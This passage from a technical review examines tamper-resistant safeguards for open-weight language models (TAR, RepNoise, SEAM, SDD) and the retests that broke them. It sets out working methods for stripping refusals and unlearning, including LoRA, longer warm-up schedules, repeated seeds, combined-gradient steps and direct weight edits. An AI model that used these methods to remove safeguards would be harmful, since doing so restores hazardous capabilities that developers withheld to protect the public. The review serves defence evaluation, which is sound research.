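Here attack(θ) is the set of weights that a simulated attacker reaches from θ, and E is the average over the attackers in the training set. L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, measured on hazardous text D_TR, and L_retain is the retain loss, measured on ordinary text D_retain. The constants λ_TR and λ_retain set how much each loss counts. They were 4 and 1 for biosecurity and cybersecurity, and 3 and 1 for chemical security.

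The retain loss has two parts:

L_retain = L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖².

L_LM is the usual prediction loss on an ordinary text x. The second part is the squared distance between the model's activations on x, h_θ(x), and those of the model from step 1, h₀(x). It penalises changes in how the model processes ordinary text, even where its predictions stay the same. In an early version of the experiments, leaving this part out lowered the defended model's MMLU score by about five points.

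Step 5 needs the gradient of L_TR with respect to the original weights, but TAR measures L_TR after an attack. Calculating this gradient exactly would require tracing how every change in the original weights alters all 64 attack steps, which is impractical for a model with billions of weights. TAR instead uses a first-order approximation. It writes the attacked weights as θ + Δ and treats the attacker's change Δ as fixed, so the gradient becomes ∇L_TR(θ + Δ), computed at the attacked weights and applied to the original ones. Like SOPHON, TAR leaves out the second-derivative term in MLAC's gradient. It therefore finds changes that would have helped at the point the attacker reached and assumes that the attacker will move in much the same way next time.

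### Why TAR maximises entropy

MLAC raised the attacker's cross-entropy, the usual prediction loss. Tamirisa and colleagues found that on Llama 3 this produced only a spike in the loss at the start of the attack, and anyone who kept training would get past it.

For unlearning, TAR instead maximises the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely. Llama 3 has 128,256 possible tokens, so its maximum entropy is ln 128,256, or about 11.76. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one wrong token has a very high cross-entropy but an entropy near zero. The right answer may also still be recoverable from its predictions, which is the weakness that MLAC's linear correction was meant to fix in two-class tasks.

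With this loss, the outer loop eventually kept entropy high at all 64 steps of the simulated attacks. The researchers describe their aim as flattening the attacker's loss at a high value instead of only raising its starting point. It is less clear why entropy does this better than cross-entropy, and the argument for it is mainly that it worked. The early spike appeared even with a capped version of cross-entropy, so the problem does not seem to be that an unlimited loss at one step can make up for low losses at the others.

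The resistance lasted well beyond the length of the simulated attacks. In one test, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a defended model on hazardous biology text for 1,000 steps. The attacker's loss levelled off after about 200 steps and never fell below 7, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 1,100 for the correct token. A model defended with an earlier unlearning method lost its protection in under 20 steps. In a comparison of simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, longer attacks produced a higher and longer plateau. This suggests that a defender can increase resistance by using more computing power, at least against attacks like the simulated ones.

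### WMDP and MMLU results

The published tests used 26 attacks for biosecurity and 24 each for the other two subjects. Most ran for 500 steps, and they differed in data, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and fine-tuning method. The researchers ran each attack three times. The table compares TAR with RMU, an unlearning method that does not simulate attackers and comes from the team that created WMDP. The MMLU scores leave out the school and university subjects closest to the removed knowledge.

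| Subject and model | MMLU before attack | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, undefended | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biosecurity, RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Biosecurity, TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security, undefended | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemical security, RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Chemical security, TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
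| Cybersecurity, undefended | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Cybersecurity, TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

Before any attack, RMU hid the knowledge about as well as TAR did and reduced general ability far less. After the attacks, models with RMU had regained most of the hidden knowledge, while models with TAR stayed close to guessing on average. TAR also outperformed adapted versions of the older methods. In biosecurity, the model with adapted MLAC scored 49.1% on MMLU and 50.6% on WMDP after attack. The model with adapted SOPHON resisted the attacks but was useless, with an MMLU score of 27.2%, barely above guessing.

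TAR lowered MMLU scores by 10.6 percentage points on average, though the defender could reduce this loss by accepting weaker resistance. With λ_TR at 1 instead of 4, the biosecurity model kept an MMLU score of 62.5%, but its average WMDP score after attack rose from 35.2% to 39.9%. The MMLU loss is present from release, so it does not make tampering less attractive.

Harmless fine-tuning still worked, at least in one subject. Tamirisa and colleagues trained an earlier biosecurity model on economics texts for 800 steps. Its score on economics questions rose from 56.7% to 64.2%, while its WMDP score stayed at 24.0%.

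### The attacks that broke TAR

An attacker needs only one recipe that works, so the average over 26 attacks is a poor measure of what a determined person could achieve. Tamirisa and colleagues published the score for each attack. On biosecurity, eighteen attacks left the model's score at 30% or below, and the other eight brought it to between 43% and 68%.

| Kind of attack on the biosecurity model | WMDP after attack |
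|---|---|
| LoRA | 68% and 62% |
| Full fine-tuning at a much lower learning rate | 60% and 61% |
| Full fine-tuning with a repeatedly restarted learning-rate schedule | 53% and 52% |
| Full fine-tuning with a different optimiser, Adadelta | 43% and 44% |

Fine-tuning with LoRA brought the score to within three points of the undefended model's 71%. LoRA is the cheapest and most common way for individuals to fine-tune a large model. All the simulated attackers in TAR's training used full fine-tuning with similar learning rates. Most of the successful attacks differed from those conditions in some way, and none needed more than 500 steps. The paper's statement that scores stayed near random chance for "nearly all attacks" overstates how well TAR held up on biosecurity.

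The defence held up better for chemical security and cybersecurity, where attacks raised the model's score to at most 38% and 36%, both roughly halfway from guessing to the undefended model's score. LoRA was again among the most successful attacks. These tests were easier for the defender in one respect, because the researchers could not find good hazardous text that the defence had never seen. For biosecurity they had an equally good, separate collection of unseen text, and attacks with it failed.

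Tamirisa and colleagues expected that later work could easily fix such weaknesses by adding the successful attacks to the simulated ones, and they had some evidence for this. An earlier version of TAR failed against attackers who mixed ordinary and hazardous text in separate phases, with a WMDP score of 63.9% after one such attack. Once the simulated attackers included a 64-step version, the score fell to 24.7%, even though the real attack ran for 1,000 steps. The average over all the attacks also fell, from 50.2% to 31.3%. But the defence had failed against that attack until the researchers thought to train against it, and a released model can't be patched once people have copies.

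### Weaker results for refusals

TAR can also protect refusals by using a different tamper-resistance loss. The simulated attack trains a copy of the model on harmful answers. The outer loop then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard training method that makes one answer more likely relative to another. Here the loss is lower when the attacked copy favours a refusal over the harmful answer.

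Tamirisa and colleagues tested this with five attacks, each making ten passes through 541 harmful conversations from a dataset that the defence had not used. They measured how often the model complied with requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests and of prompts designed to get round refusals. After the attacks, the average attack success rate was 72.5% for the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 63.9% for the model with TAR (the paper's text gives 61.7%).

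The defended model was also worse before any tampering. Its attack success rate was 31.4%, more than twice the ordinary model's 14.7%, and its score for conversation quality fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The researchers respond that they optimised for behaviour after tampering and that a defender could combine TAR with a stronger ordinary safeguard.

The same test included a RepNoise model, which had an attack success rate of 74.5% after the attacks. That model was based on Llama 2 and the others mostly on Llama 3, so the figure isn't a fair basis for ranking the two defences. It indicates that RepNoise gave little protection against harmful data outside its training set, which is consistent with the result on HEx-PHI.

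### Does TAR bind the safeguard to general ability?

TAR's formula measures the retain loss at θ, the weights before the attack, and measures only the tamper-resistance loss at attack(θ), the weights after it. The formula therefore has no term for raising or lowering an attacked model's performance on ordinary tasks. Like RepNoise, TAR is an anchoring defence, meaning that it is designed to keep hazardous knowledge from coming back but adds no deliberate penalty if it does.

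A safeguard is entangled only if an attack that defeats it also makes the model less capable. In their main results, Tamirisa and colleagues report MMLU scores only from before the attacks, so these results don't show whether the models that regained their knowledge through LoRA or a lower learning rate lost any general ability.

### From thousands of steps to hundreds

The first version of the TAR paper claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". Tamirisa and colleagues had tested 28 attacks, of which most ran for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000, and they assumed that attackers could run a similar number of steps. The version published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025 claims resistance to hundreds of steps, and its attacks run for 500, the example limit in its threat model. By then independent researchers had retested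 the defence and found that it failed more easily than the first version had suggested.

The two sets of averages are not directly comparable. TAR's biosecurity score after attack rose from 31.3% to 35.2% between versions, but RMU's also rose, from 57.7% to 64.9%, so the newer attacks were more effective even though they were shorter. The first version had already described TAR as not robust to LoRA attacks. It also warned that tamper resistance, though it raises an attacker's initial costs, "can eventually be circumvented".

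## December 2024: independent retests of the two leading defences

In December 2024, researchers at Princeton University and Google released a retest of RepNoise and TAR, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which ICLR published the following year. They found that both defences could fail against attacks that the defences' developers had reported as unsuccessful. Often, running the same attack a few more times was enough. The team was open to the idea of durable safeguards. The paper's first author, Xiangyu Qi, had led the 2023 measurements of harmful fine-tuning, and its last, Peter Henderson, had helped develop MLAC.

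### Attacks within the original threat models

Qi and colleagues chose these two defences because both papers stated which attackers they had in mind and what would count as failure. Both assumed an attacker who changes the weights only by fine-tuning, so the retest left out other methods, such as deleting selected weights. Qi and colleagues tested the RepNoise model that Rosati and colleagues had released and the TAR model for biosecurity, but not TAR for refusals, where even the original paper had reported only a small gain. They consulted both teams to check that they had reproduced the methods correctly.

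The retesters treated tampering as a security problem, in which a defence has to withstand the best attack within the stated limits. They did not measure how well the defences prevent accidental tampering.

### Five runs instead of one

Fine-tuning software normally shuffles the training examples into an order that depends on the random seed. Each step uses only a small batch of them, so a different order leads to different weight updates.

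The RepNoise code did not shuffle the attacker's data, and it always picked the most likely next token when the attacked model answered a question. Each attack therefore had only one possible outcome, which Qi and colleagues reproduced. They then turned on shuffling and ran each attack with five seeds, otherwise keeping the original code, data and settings. At the two highest of the three learning rates, the most successful run left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. The published scores lay within the range of the five runs, so they were genuine but happened to favour the defence.

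The team repeated three of the original attacks on TAR, each lasting 1,000 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of them failed completely and that the third raised the model's score on the biology part of WMDP to about 45%. With five seeds, the best run of each attack raised the defended model's score from about 25% to more than 60%. The undefended model scored about 71%.

A few repetitions matter so much because the attacker can keep the best result. If a single run succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attack that works 30% of the time has an 83% chance of working at least once in five tries. A defender who reports a single run, or the average of several, can therefore miss a weakness that a patient attacker would find.

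The TAR code was set to shuffle the data, but a software library it relied on could override the chosen seed with a default one. Tamirisa and colleagues later confirmed the fault and found that, because of it, the data orders in their test attacks were a subset of those in the simulated attacks used to train the defence. Their original tests had therefore never tried TAR on a new data order.

### Errors in the attack software

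Qi and colleagues also found a mistake in the RepNoise team's fine-tuning program. An attacker wants the model to learn the harmful answers, so the loss should cover only the tokens in those answers. The program also counted the tokens in the questions and in the padding, which is filler added to make all the texts in a batch the same length. Part of each training step therefore trained the model to predict padding.

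When the researchers switched to a widely used trainer from Hugging Face and computed the loss only on the answers, the attacks worked more consistently, and the defended model became as harmful as the undefended one. The paper attributes the difference solely to the trainer, but its appendix shows that the team also changed how the attacked models generated their answers, from always taking the most probable token to sampling at random. The comparison therefore can't isolate the trainer's effect. The defence still fails, because an attacker can make both changes.

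Another flaw in the original RepNoise test was that 75.3% of its questions and answers also appeared in the training data for both the defence and the attack. This overlap could have helped either side, because both had trained on test material. Qi and colleagues assembled 4,986 new attack examples and 699 new test questions from the same BeaverTails collection, with no overlap between the two sets or with the defence's training data. They found no significant difference between the defended and undefended models after the attacks.

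The standard trainer made the attacks on TAR steadier as well. The retest also confirmed Tamirisa and colleagues' finding that LoRA largely broke TAR.

### How TAR upset the attacker's training

The most informative change was to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the training steps varies over a run. One of the original attacks on TAR used a brief warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero, and then held the rate constant. In the retest, this attack succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Qi and colleagues lengthened the warm-up and let the rate decline afterwards. Every run then recovered most of the WMDP score, without using more compute.

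They had arrived at this change by examining how TAR interfered with an attack. In the less reliable attacks, the attacker's loss shot up in the first few steps, where the gradients were extremely large. They suspect that these gradients moved the weights too far and broke the model. A longer warm-up keeps the early steps small. With it, the jump mostly disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero.

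However, these attacks used the AdamW optimiser, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size, so a large gradient does not always produce a large step. After a burst of huge gradients, the average stays high for some time and the following steps are very small. These small steps might also help explain why the attacks stalled. The study does not separate the two explanations, but in both, a disturbance in the attacker's training stalls the attack, and the hazardous knowledge could still be in the model.

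Two details in the TAR paper by Tamirisa and colleagues fit this diagnosis. None of the simulated attacks used to train TAR included a warm-up, so it was not trained to resist attacks that start gently. In the team's own attacks, just lowering the learning rate had brought the WMDP score back to about 60%.

The same paper concedes that when TAR kept the WMDP score low after an attack, the model's general knowledge score was also low. This looks like self-destruction, since the attacker is left with a damaged model. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because preserving general ability after tampering is the attacker's responsibility. They add that it could harm honest users, whose models might perform badly if their fine-tuning data accidentally included hazardous text.

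TAR's safeguard would count as entangled only if the successful attacks also lowered general ability. Qi and colleagues report only WMDP scores for the TAR models they attacked, so their results don't show whether general ability fell.

### Knowledge that returned without hazardous text

If a model has lost some knowledge, training on texts that don't contain it shouldn't bring it back. Qi and colleagues used this principle to test whether the two defences had removed harmful information or only made it hard to reach.

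They fine-tuned the TAR model on its retain set, the texts whose content the defence was meant to preserve. With the longer warm-up, this largely restored the WMDP biology score. This is imperfect evidence that the knowledge had survived, because the retain set consists of biology-related texts that Tamirisa and colleagues had separated from the hazardous set using another language model's labels, and some relevant material could have ended up in the retain set. But in some runs, training on biology texts also restored the model's scores in chemical security and cybersecurity. The model could hardly have learned cybersecurity from biology texts, so that knowledge must have survived in the weights.

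RepNoise failed a similar test. Fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples made the defended model answer many harmful questions. One set taught the model to adopt an obedient persona, and the other consisted of ordinary Alpaca instructions selected because the model represented them internally in a similar way to harmful examples. Neither set explained how to do anything dangerous. The RepNoise team's own probes had already raised doubt about whether the noise removes information, and this result supports that doubt.

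### Contaminated data and a second TAR release

Tamirisa and colleagues released two versions of the TAR biosecurity model, and the first scored higher when the questions were formatted differently. The usual WMDP procedure gives the model a bare multiple-choice question and compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token. The first version scored about 25% this way. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's normal chat format, the model tended to answer in sentences. They had people and OpenAI's GPT-4o identify the chosen option in each answer, and by either method the score exceeded 45%. Adding the special token that marks the beginning of a text raised the score under the usual procedure from 24.0% to 39.8%. Neither change involved fine-tuning, so an ordinary user could have reached this knowledge without tampering with the model.

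Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) announced a data contamination problem and a corrected model in a notice dated 14 October 2024 in *tamper-resistance*, the project's public code repository. The instructions and answers meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities had contained a significant amount of the biology that TAR was trying to remove, so one part of the training loss had been preserving what another part was suppressing. Because the contaminated data consisted of instructions and answers, it would also make sense for the knowledge to survive mainly in the chat format, though this isn't stated in the notice.

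The TAR team retrained the model on cleaned data with the same method and settings. This second release scored between 24% and 28% in all four combinations of chat format and opening token that Qi and colleagues tried, so the fix worked. At the team's request, the retest used the corrected model for its fine-tuning attacks, which means contamination did not cause the failures under repeated runs and gentler schedules.

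### The price paid by the defended model

The TAR paper had measured the general ability of its unlearning models mainly with MMLU, on which the defence lowered scores by about ten percentage points. Qi and colleagues ran a wider set of tests on the two released models, before any attack, and found much larger losses.

| Test, before any attack | Undefended | First TAR release | Second TAR release |
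|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| BBH, difficult reasoning tasks | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval, programming | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| SORRY-Bench, compliance with harmful requests | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| HEx-PHI, compliance with harmful requests | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

MMLU didn't detect most of the damage because it only compares the probabilities of four letters. A model can rank the letters fairly well and still be unable to write a coherent solution. The second TAR model produced unrelated word fragments and pieces of code when asked how much a woman earns by selling her ducks' eggs. Some of the GSM8K failures may have been formatting errors, since the test marks an answer as wrong if it doesn't end in the required form, but an answer like this one contains no solution.

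The model's answers to harmless biology questions were often garbled too. The researchers had GPT-4o generate 100 such questions, including "What is microbiology?", and checked by hand that none asked for knowledge useful for weapons. They measured the answers' fluency by their perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model. Perplexity is e raised to the average prediction loss, and it is low for ordinary prose and high for random words. The answers' perplexity was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first TAR release and 16.4 for the second. The cleaner data had made TAR better at suppressing hazardous biology, but it had also made the damage to basic biology answers worse.

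These figures slightly favour TAR. The defended models' scores depended so heavily on the opening token that Qi and colleagues ran each test in the table with and without it and reported the better result. With the token, the second release scored 0.1% on the mathematics problems and zero on programming. The token changed the undefended model's scores on those two tests by a few points at most.

TAR also weakened the model's refusals. The second release's answers to 18.8% of HEx-PHI requests received the highest harmfulness grade, more than four times the undefended model's rate. The researchers suggest that TAR's training undid some of the model's earlier refusal training, as harmless fine-tuning can. A developer who released this model to limit biological misuse would have made it more likely to help with other kinds of harm.

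All this damage, like the MMLU loss, was present at release, so it would not deter tampering. It would instead give users a reason to try to undo it, although the study does not test whether an attack that restores the hazardous knowledge would also restore mathematical ability.

### What the two teams replied

In the final version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged the contamination and the shuffling fault, and reproduced the finding that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps depends on the order of the data. They maintained that the resistance holds for 500 steps. In five repeats of one attack, the attacker's loss stayed on a high plateau for about that long, then began to vary widely between runs. They therefore claimed resistance to hundreds of steps, not thousands.

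The narrower claim is better supported but has exceptions. LoRA broke the biosecurity model within 500 steps in the team's own tests. Their 26 attacks don't include the learning-rate schedule that worked most reliably in the retest, a longer warm-up followed by a decline. The retest used that schedule only for runs of 1,000 steps. The published scores are also averages over three runs, so a single successful run can go unnoticed.

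Rosati and colleagues do not appear to have published a separate reply. In the abstract of their final paper, which predates the retest, they had already cautioned that RepNoise generalises to unseen kinds of harm only if these come from the same distribution as the attack data. They also mentioned areas where the method "remains ineffective". These limits do not explain the new results, though, because the new attack examples came from BeaverTails, the dataset used to train the defence.

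### Rating a safeguard like a safe

Qi and colleagues recommend that developers claim resistance only against stated tools and budgets, as testing laboratories do when they certify safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating must withstand an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and a buyer can judge whether that is long enough for a guard to arrive. Similarly, a developer might claim that a safeguard survives full fine-tuning for 500 steps within a given range of learning rates, while disclosing that LoRA defeats it. The analogy is limited because no guard interrupts someone working on a downloaded model, and one person who succeeds can supply everyone else with copies.

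Within the stated limits, the researchers want testers to look for the worst case by repeating each attack with several seeds, using well-tested training software and designing attacks around how the particular defence works. They also want testers to choose attacks so that their number doesn't mislead. The first version of the TAR paper tested its biosecurity model against 28 "adversaries", but 20 were variations of fine-tuning on the same dataset and only two used LoRA. The two most effective attacks therefore had little influence on the average. Before claiming that a model has unlearned something, developers should also try other prompt formats and fine-tune it on unrelated data.

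Qi and colleagues concede that defences like these may still force attackers to use more resources in some cases, and that protection against accidental damage would be useful even if determined attackers could get through. Their compute estimates suggest that the increase was small for the two models they tested. One full fine-tuning attack on TAR with the more reliable schedule took about 9 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per weight per token, or about 7 × 10²³ in total for Llama 3's 8 billion weights and roughly 15 trillion tokens. Five such attacks would use less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to pretrain the original model.

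## 2025: models designed to collapse under harmful fine-tuning

RepNoise and TAR had no term that penalised an attacker for making the model harmful. In 2025, three research groups built self-destruction defences for language models, called SEAM, SDD and CTRAP. These defences are meant to make a model lose general ability if an attacker fine-tunes it to be harmful, and they come closer than earlier methods to an entangled safeguard.

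### How SEAM opposes the gradients

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, argue that earlier defences failed because the gradient of the harmful loss still led the attacker somewhere useful. Their method, SEAM, minimises

L = L_ul + α · L_up + β · L_sd,

where α and β set the weights of the second and third terms.

- L_sd is the self-destruction term. It is the cosine of the angle between g_h, the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, and g_b, the gradient of the loss on harmless ones (the benign loss). The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are exactly opposed. Training pushes it down, so that a step that lowers the harmful loss raises the benign loss.
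- L_ul is the unlearning term. It raises the prediction loss on harmful answers, at every layer and with a logarithm to limit its influence, as in RepNoise. An attacker who starts from a higher loss needs more steps, and each step does further damage.
- L_up is the prediction loss on refusals that GPT-4o wrote for the same harmful requests. Without it, the released model's general ability fell almost to the level of guessing.

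The harmful examples were 4,000 questions and answers from BeaverTails, and the harmless ones were 4,000 from Alpaca. Training took 500 steps.

L_sd is hard to train on because it already consists of gradients, so its own gradient involves second derivatives. For a model with 7 billion weights, the full matrix of second derivatives has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. SEAM avoids computing it. Let u_h and u_b be the two gradients scaled to length 1, and let c be their cosine. Then

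∇L_sd = H_h(u_b − c·u_h)/‖g_h‖ + H_b(u_h − c·u_b)/‖g_b‖,

where H_h and H_b are the matrices of second derivatives of the harmful and benign losses. The formula needs only the product of each matrix with one vector. Such a product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along the vector, and the software can estimate it from two ordinary gradients:

Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ)] / ε.

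Four gradient calculations, two for each loss, therefore replace both matrices. Wang and colleagues prove that the error is at most about (ε/2)(K_h/‖g_h‖ + K_b/‖g_b‖), where K_h and K_b bound how quickly the curvature of each loss changes. A smaller ε shrinks this bound but increases the rounding error from subtracting two nearly equal gradients. The researchers used ε = 0.001. Values of 0.000001, or 0.01 and above, either damaged the released model or weakened the trap. Even with this approximation, L_sd roughly tripled the training time.

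### Weak and strong attacks on SEAM

The main experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat. Attackers fine-tuned it at five learning rates for 250 steps on 1,000 harmful BeaverTails examples that SEAM had not used. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the answers. The zero-shot score is the average accuracy on four benchmarks, including MMLU, without training for them, and guessing gives roughly 25%. The scores after attack are averages over 20 random seeds.

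| Learning rate of the attack | Undefended, harmfulness | Undefended, zero-shot | SEAM, harmfulness | SEAM, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 5.0% | 51.6% | 5.0% | 50.8% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 47.3% | 51.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 77.5% | 50.6% | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 80.4% | 49.7% | 5.5% | 39.3% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 78.8% | 49.8% | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 79.5% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

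Under the weaker attacks, SEAM mostly worked as an anchoring defence. In the sample answers at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the model still refused in normal prose, though its zero-shot score had already dropped by eight points. At 10⁻⁴ it collapsed and produced strings of words such as "to", "the" and "a" mixed with punctuation. The undefended model lost almost no ability under the same attacks, so the defence caused the collapse, not a careless attack recipe.

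The gradient term seems to cause the collapse. When Wang and colleagues reduced β from 0.01 to 0.0001, the model had a harmfulness score of 67.5% and a zero-shot score of 47.3% after the attack at 10⁻⁴. With β at 0.001, the scores after the same attack were 0.0% and 25.1%. Their plots, in which the harmful and harmless gradients point more than 90 degrees apart, are weaker evidence because they show only two of the many directions in which the gradients vary.

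SEAM lowered the zero-shot scores of two newer models before any attack. The score of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model fell from 61.5% to 55.2%, a much larger drop than Llama 2's, and that of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 65.9% to 63.3%. Both models collapsed under strong attacks, as Llama 2 had.

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its zero-shot score stays above 30%. They report that none of the main attacks on Llama 2 achieved this, but three results elsewhere in the paper meet both conditions. One attack left the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model with 12.6% harmfulness and a zero-shot score of 35.5%, and another left a 3-billion-weight version with 17.5% and 40.4%. The defence still had a large effect in both cases, since undefended versions reached about 78% harmfulness under the same attacks and the defended models lost at least a fifth of their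 zero-shot score. In the third case, the attacker used categories of harm that SEAM's training had not covered. The weakest attack brought harmfulness to 11.7%, compared with 27.1% for the undefended model, and left the zero-shot score at 49.7%. Stronger attacks with the same categories made the model collapse.

### Why opposed gradients are not inseparable

A small example shows how much protection opposed gradients can give. Suppose g_h and g_b both have length 1 and their cosine is −0.8. An attacker takes one step against g_h with a learning rate of 0.1. To first order, meaning that the step is small enough to ignore curvature, the losses change as follows:

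- harmful loss: −0.1 × (g_h · g_h) = −0.10
- benign loss: −0.1 × (g_h · g_b) = +0.08

The attacker lowers the harmful loss by 0.10 but reduces the model's general ability, raising the benign loss by 0.08. SEAM tries to impose this trade-off. But the attacker can lower both losses by instead taking a step of −0.1 × (g_h + g_b), which changes each loss by −0.1 × (1 − 0.8) = −0.02.

This works for almost any pair of gradients. If they have different lengths, the attacker can scale each to length 1, giving u_h and u_b, and move along −(u_h + u_b). The harmful loss then changes at the rate −‖g_h‖(1 + c) and the benign loss at the rate −‖g_b‖(1 + c), so both fall unless c = −1 or one of the gradients is zero. When c = −1, the gradients are exactly opposed, and any small move that lowers one loss raises the other. When a gradient is zero, no direction changes that loss to first order.

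Opposing the gradients does slow the attacker down. For steps of equal length, progress on the harmful loss along the shared direction is √((1 + c)/2) times what it would be along the harmful gradient alone, where c is the cosine between the harmful and benign gradients. This factor is about 0.32 for a cosine of −0.8 and 0.07 for −0.99, so the attacker would need about 3 or 14 times as many steps. The safeguard takes longer to remove, but the attacker doesn't lose capability by removing it, because the benign loss falls along the way.

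The calculation applies at only one setting of the weights. As the weights move, both gradients change, and the shared direction could shrink or lead to a dead end before the model becomes harmful. The calculation proves that coupling the losses along one direction is a much weaker property than making them inseparable, but not that an attacker can always reach a model that is both harmful and capable. SEAM also measures its cosine on particular datasets, and other harmless text would give a different g_b.

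### Adaptive attacks by SEAM's own developers

Wang and colleagues tried several attacks that take the defence into account. The table gives results for Llama 2, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ in every row except the last.

| Change to the attack | Harmfulness | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| Adding a loss on ordinary text, with a weight of 0.2 | 9.4% | 44.6% |
| Training on 20% harmful and 80% ordinary examples | 9.5% | 50.8% |
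| Trying to reverse the gradient term while attacking | 8.2% | 35.5% |
| Leaving the middle layers unchanged | 6.1% | 45.1% |
| Learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for 12,500 steps | 9.9% | 39.2% |

Adding random noise to the attacker's gradients also made little difference. None of these attacks reached 10% harmfulness, although three came close. Extending the run in the last row to 50,000 steps led to a complete collapse.

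Given the example above, the two attacks that use ordinary text matter most. In that example, a combined step along −(g_h + w·g_b) lowers both losses only if the weight w is between 0.8 and 1.25. A smaller weight raises the benign loss, and a larger one raises the harmful loss. Wang and colleagues tested added weights of up to 0.2 and mixtures with at most 20% harmful examples, roughly equivalent to weights of 4 and above. If the real gradients were similar in length, the first set of tests would fall below the range that helps an attacker and the second above it.

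The results fit this reading. Raising the added weight from 0 to 0.2 moved both scores in the attacker's favour, while the mixture preserved general ability but kept harmfulness low. The published tests left a wide gap, but this doesn't show that a different balance would have succeeded, because in a real model the gradients may differ in length and the range may lie elsewhere. The researchers' suggestions for future work include attacks that pursue a specific harmful task while preserving general ability.

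One attack defeated SEAM by editing the weights directly to suppress refusals, without fine-tuning on harmful answers. It succeeded on 98% of harmful requests with SEAM, compared with 99% with the undefended model. SEAM's trap is built from fine-tuning gradients, so it has no obvious way to affect such an edit. The result also suggests that the unlearning term left much of the model's ability to answer harmful requests in place. Wang and colleagues give no zero-shot score for the edited model, so the test doesn't show whether it lost any general ability. Further training on 500 more varied refusals cut the success rate to 36%, but they didn't test whether an attacker could undo that training first.

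### SDD and irrelevant answers

In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to bind harmful and ordinary behaviour through the training data alone. Their method, self-degraded defence, pairs each harmful request with a fluent answer to some other question. For example, a request for help with bullying a child online gets a short biography of J.K. Rowling. They took harmful requests from 14 categories in BeaverTails and drew the answers at random from two collections of good-quality instruction data. They used a second model to compare each request with its answer, and replaced any answer that was too similar in meaning. They then ran ordinary fine-tuning on about 8,000 of these pairs for 500 steps.

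The idea is that an attacker must make these fluent answers less likely in order to make harmful ones more likely. If the model uses the same machinery to write good answers everywhere, suppressing them should damage its general ability. Chen and colleagues support this with a derivation based on a preference formula, but the probability they say will fall is calculated under an ideal model that stays fixed throughout training, so it cannot fall. The derivation also doesn't explain why damage to answers about bullying should spread to answers about geography.

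They also offer a theorem, which treats a model as a collection of features. Invariant features predict the right answer in every setting, and spurious features do so only in some. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

1. Fine-tuning produces a weighted average of the original model and a model that is nearly ideal for the attacker's data.
2. The random noise in the features is small.
3. Different features are orthogonal, so they don't interfere with one another.

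According to the theorem, these assumptions imply that harmful fine-tuning can lower accuracy on general tasks when the original model has more invariant features and fewer spurious ones than the attacker's ideal model.

The final inequality in the printed proof can't hold, because it requires a sum of non-negative terms to be smaller than a part of itself. An earlier step still supports the claim. Let v and s be the numbers of invariant and spurious features in the original model, v* and s* the same for the attacker's ideal model, and p the chance that a spurious feature stops tracking the right answer. If the two models share no features, accuracy falls whenever

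[(1 − p)(s + s*) + v + v*] / √(s + s*) < [(1 − p)s + v] / √s.

With p = 0.5, v = 10, s = 1, v* = 1 and s* = 20, the left side is about 4.7 and the right side is 10.5, so suitable cases exist. But the theorem doesn't show that SDD training puts a model into such a case, and it doesn't give the size of the drop. It also applies to undefended models, and the undefended Llama 2 in the SEAM tests kept almost all of its ability after harmful fine-tuning.

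The case for SDD therefore depends on its experiments. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples and measured the share of answers that received the highest harmfulness grade. This share was 50.0%, 80.3% and 80.0% for the undefended model and zero each time with SDD, although the measure doesn't count lower grades of harm. When they applied SDD to the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which has no built-in refusals, the share was between 15% and 21%, compared with 43% to 57% without the defence.

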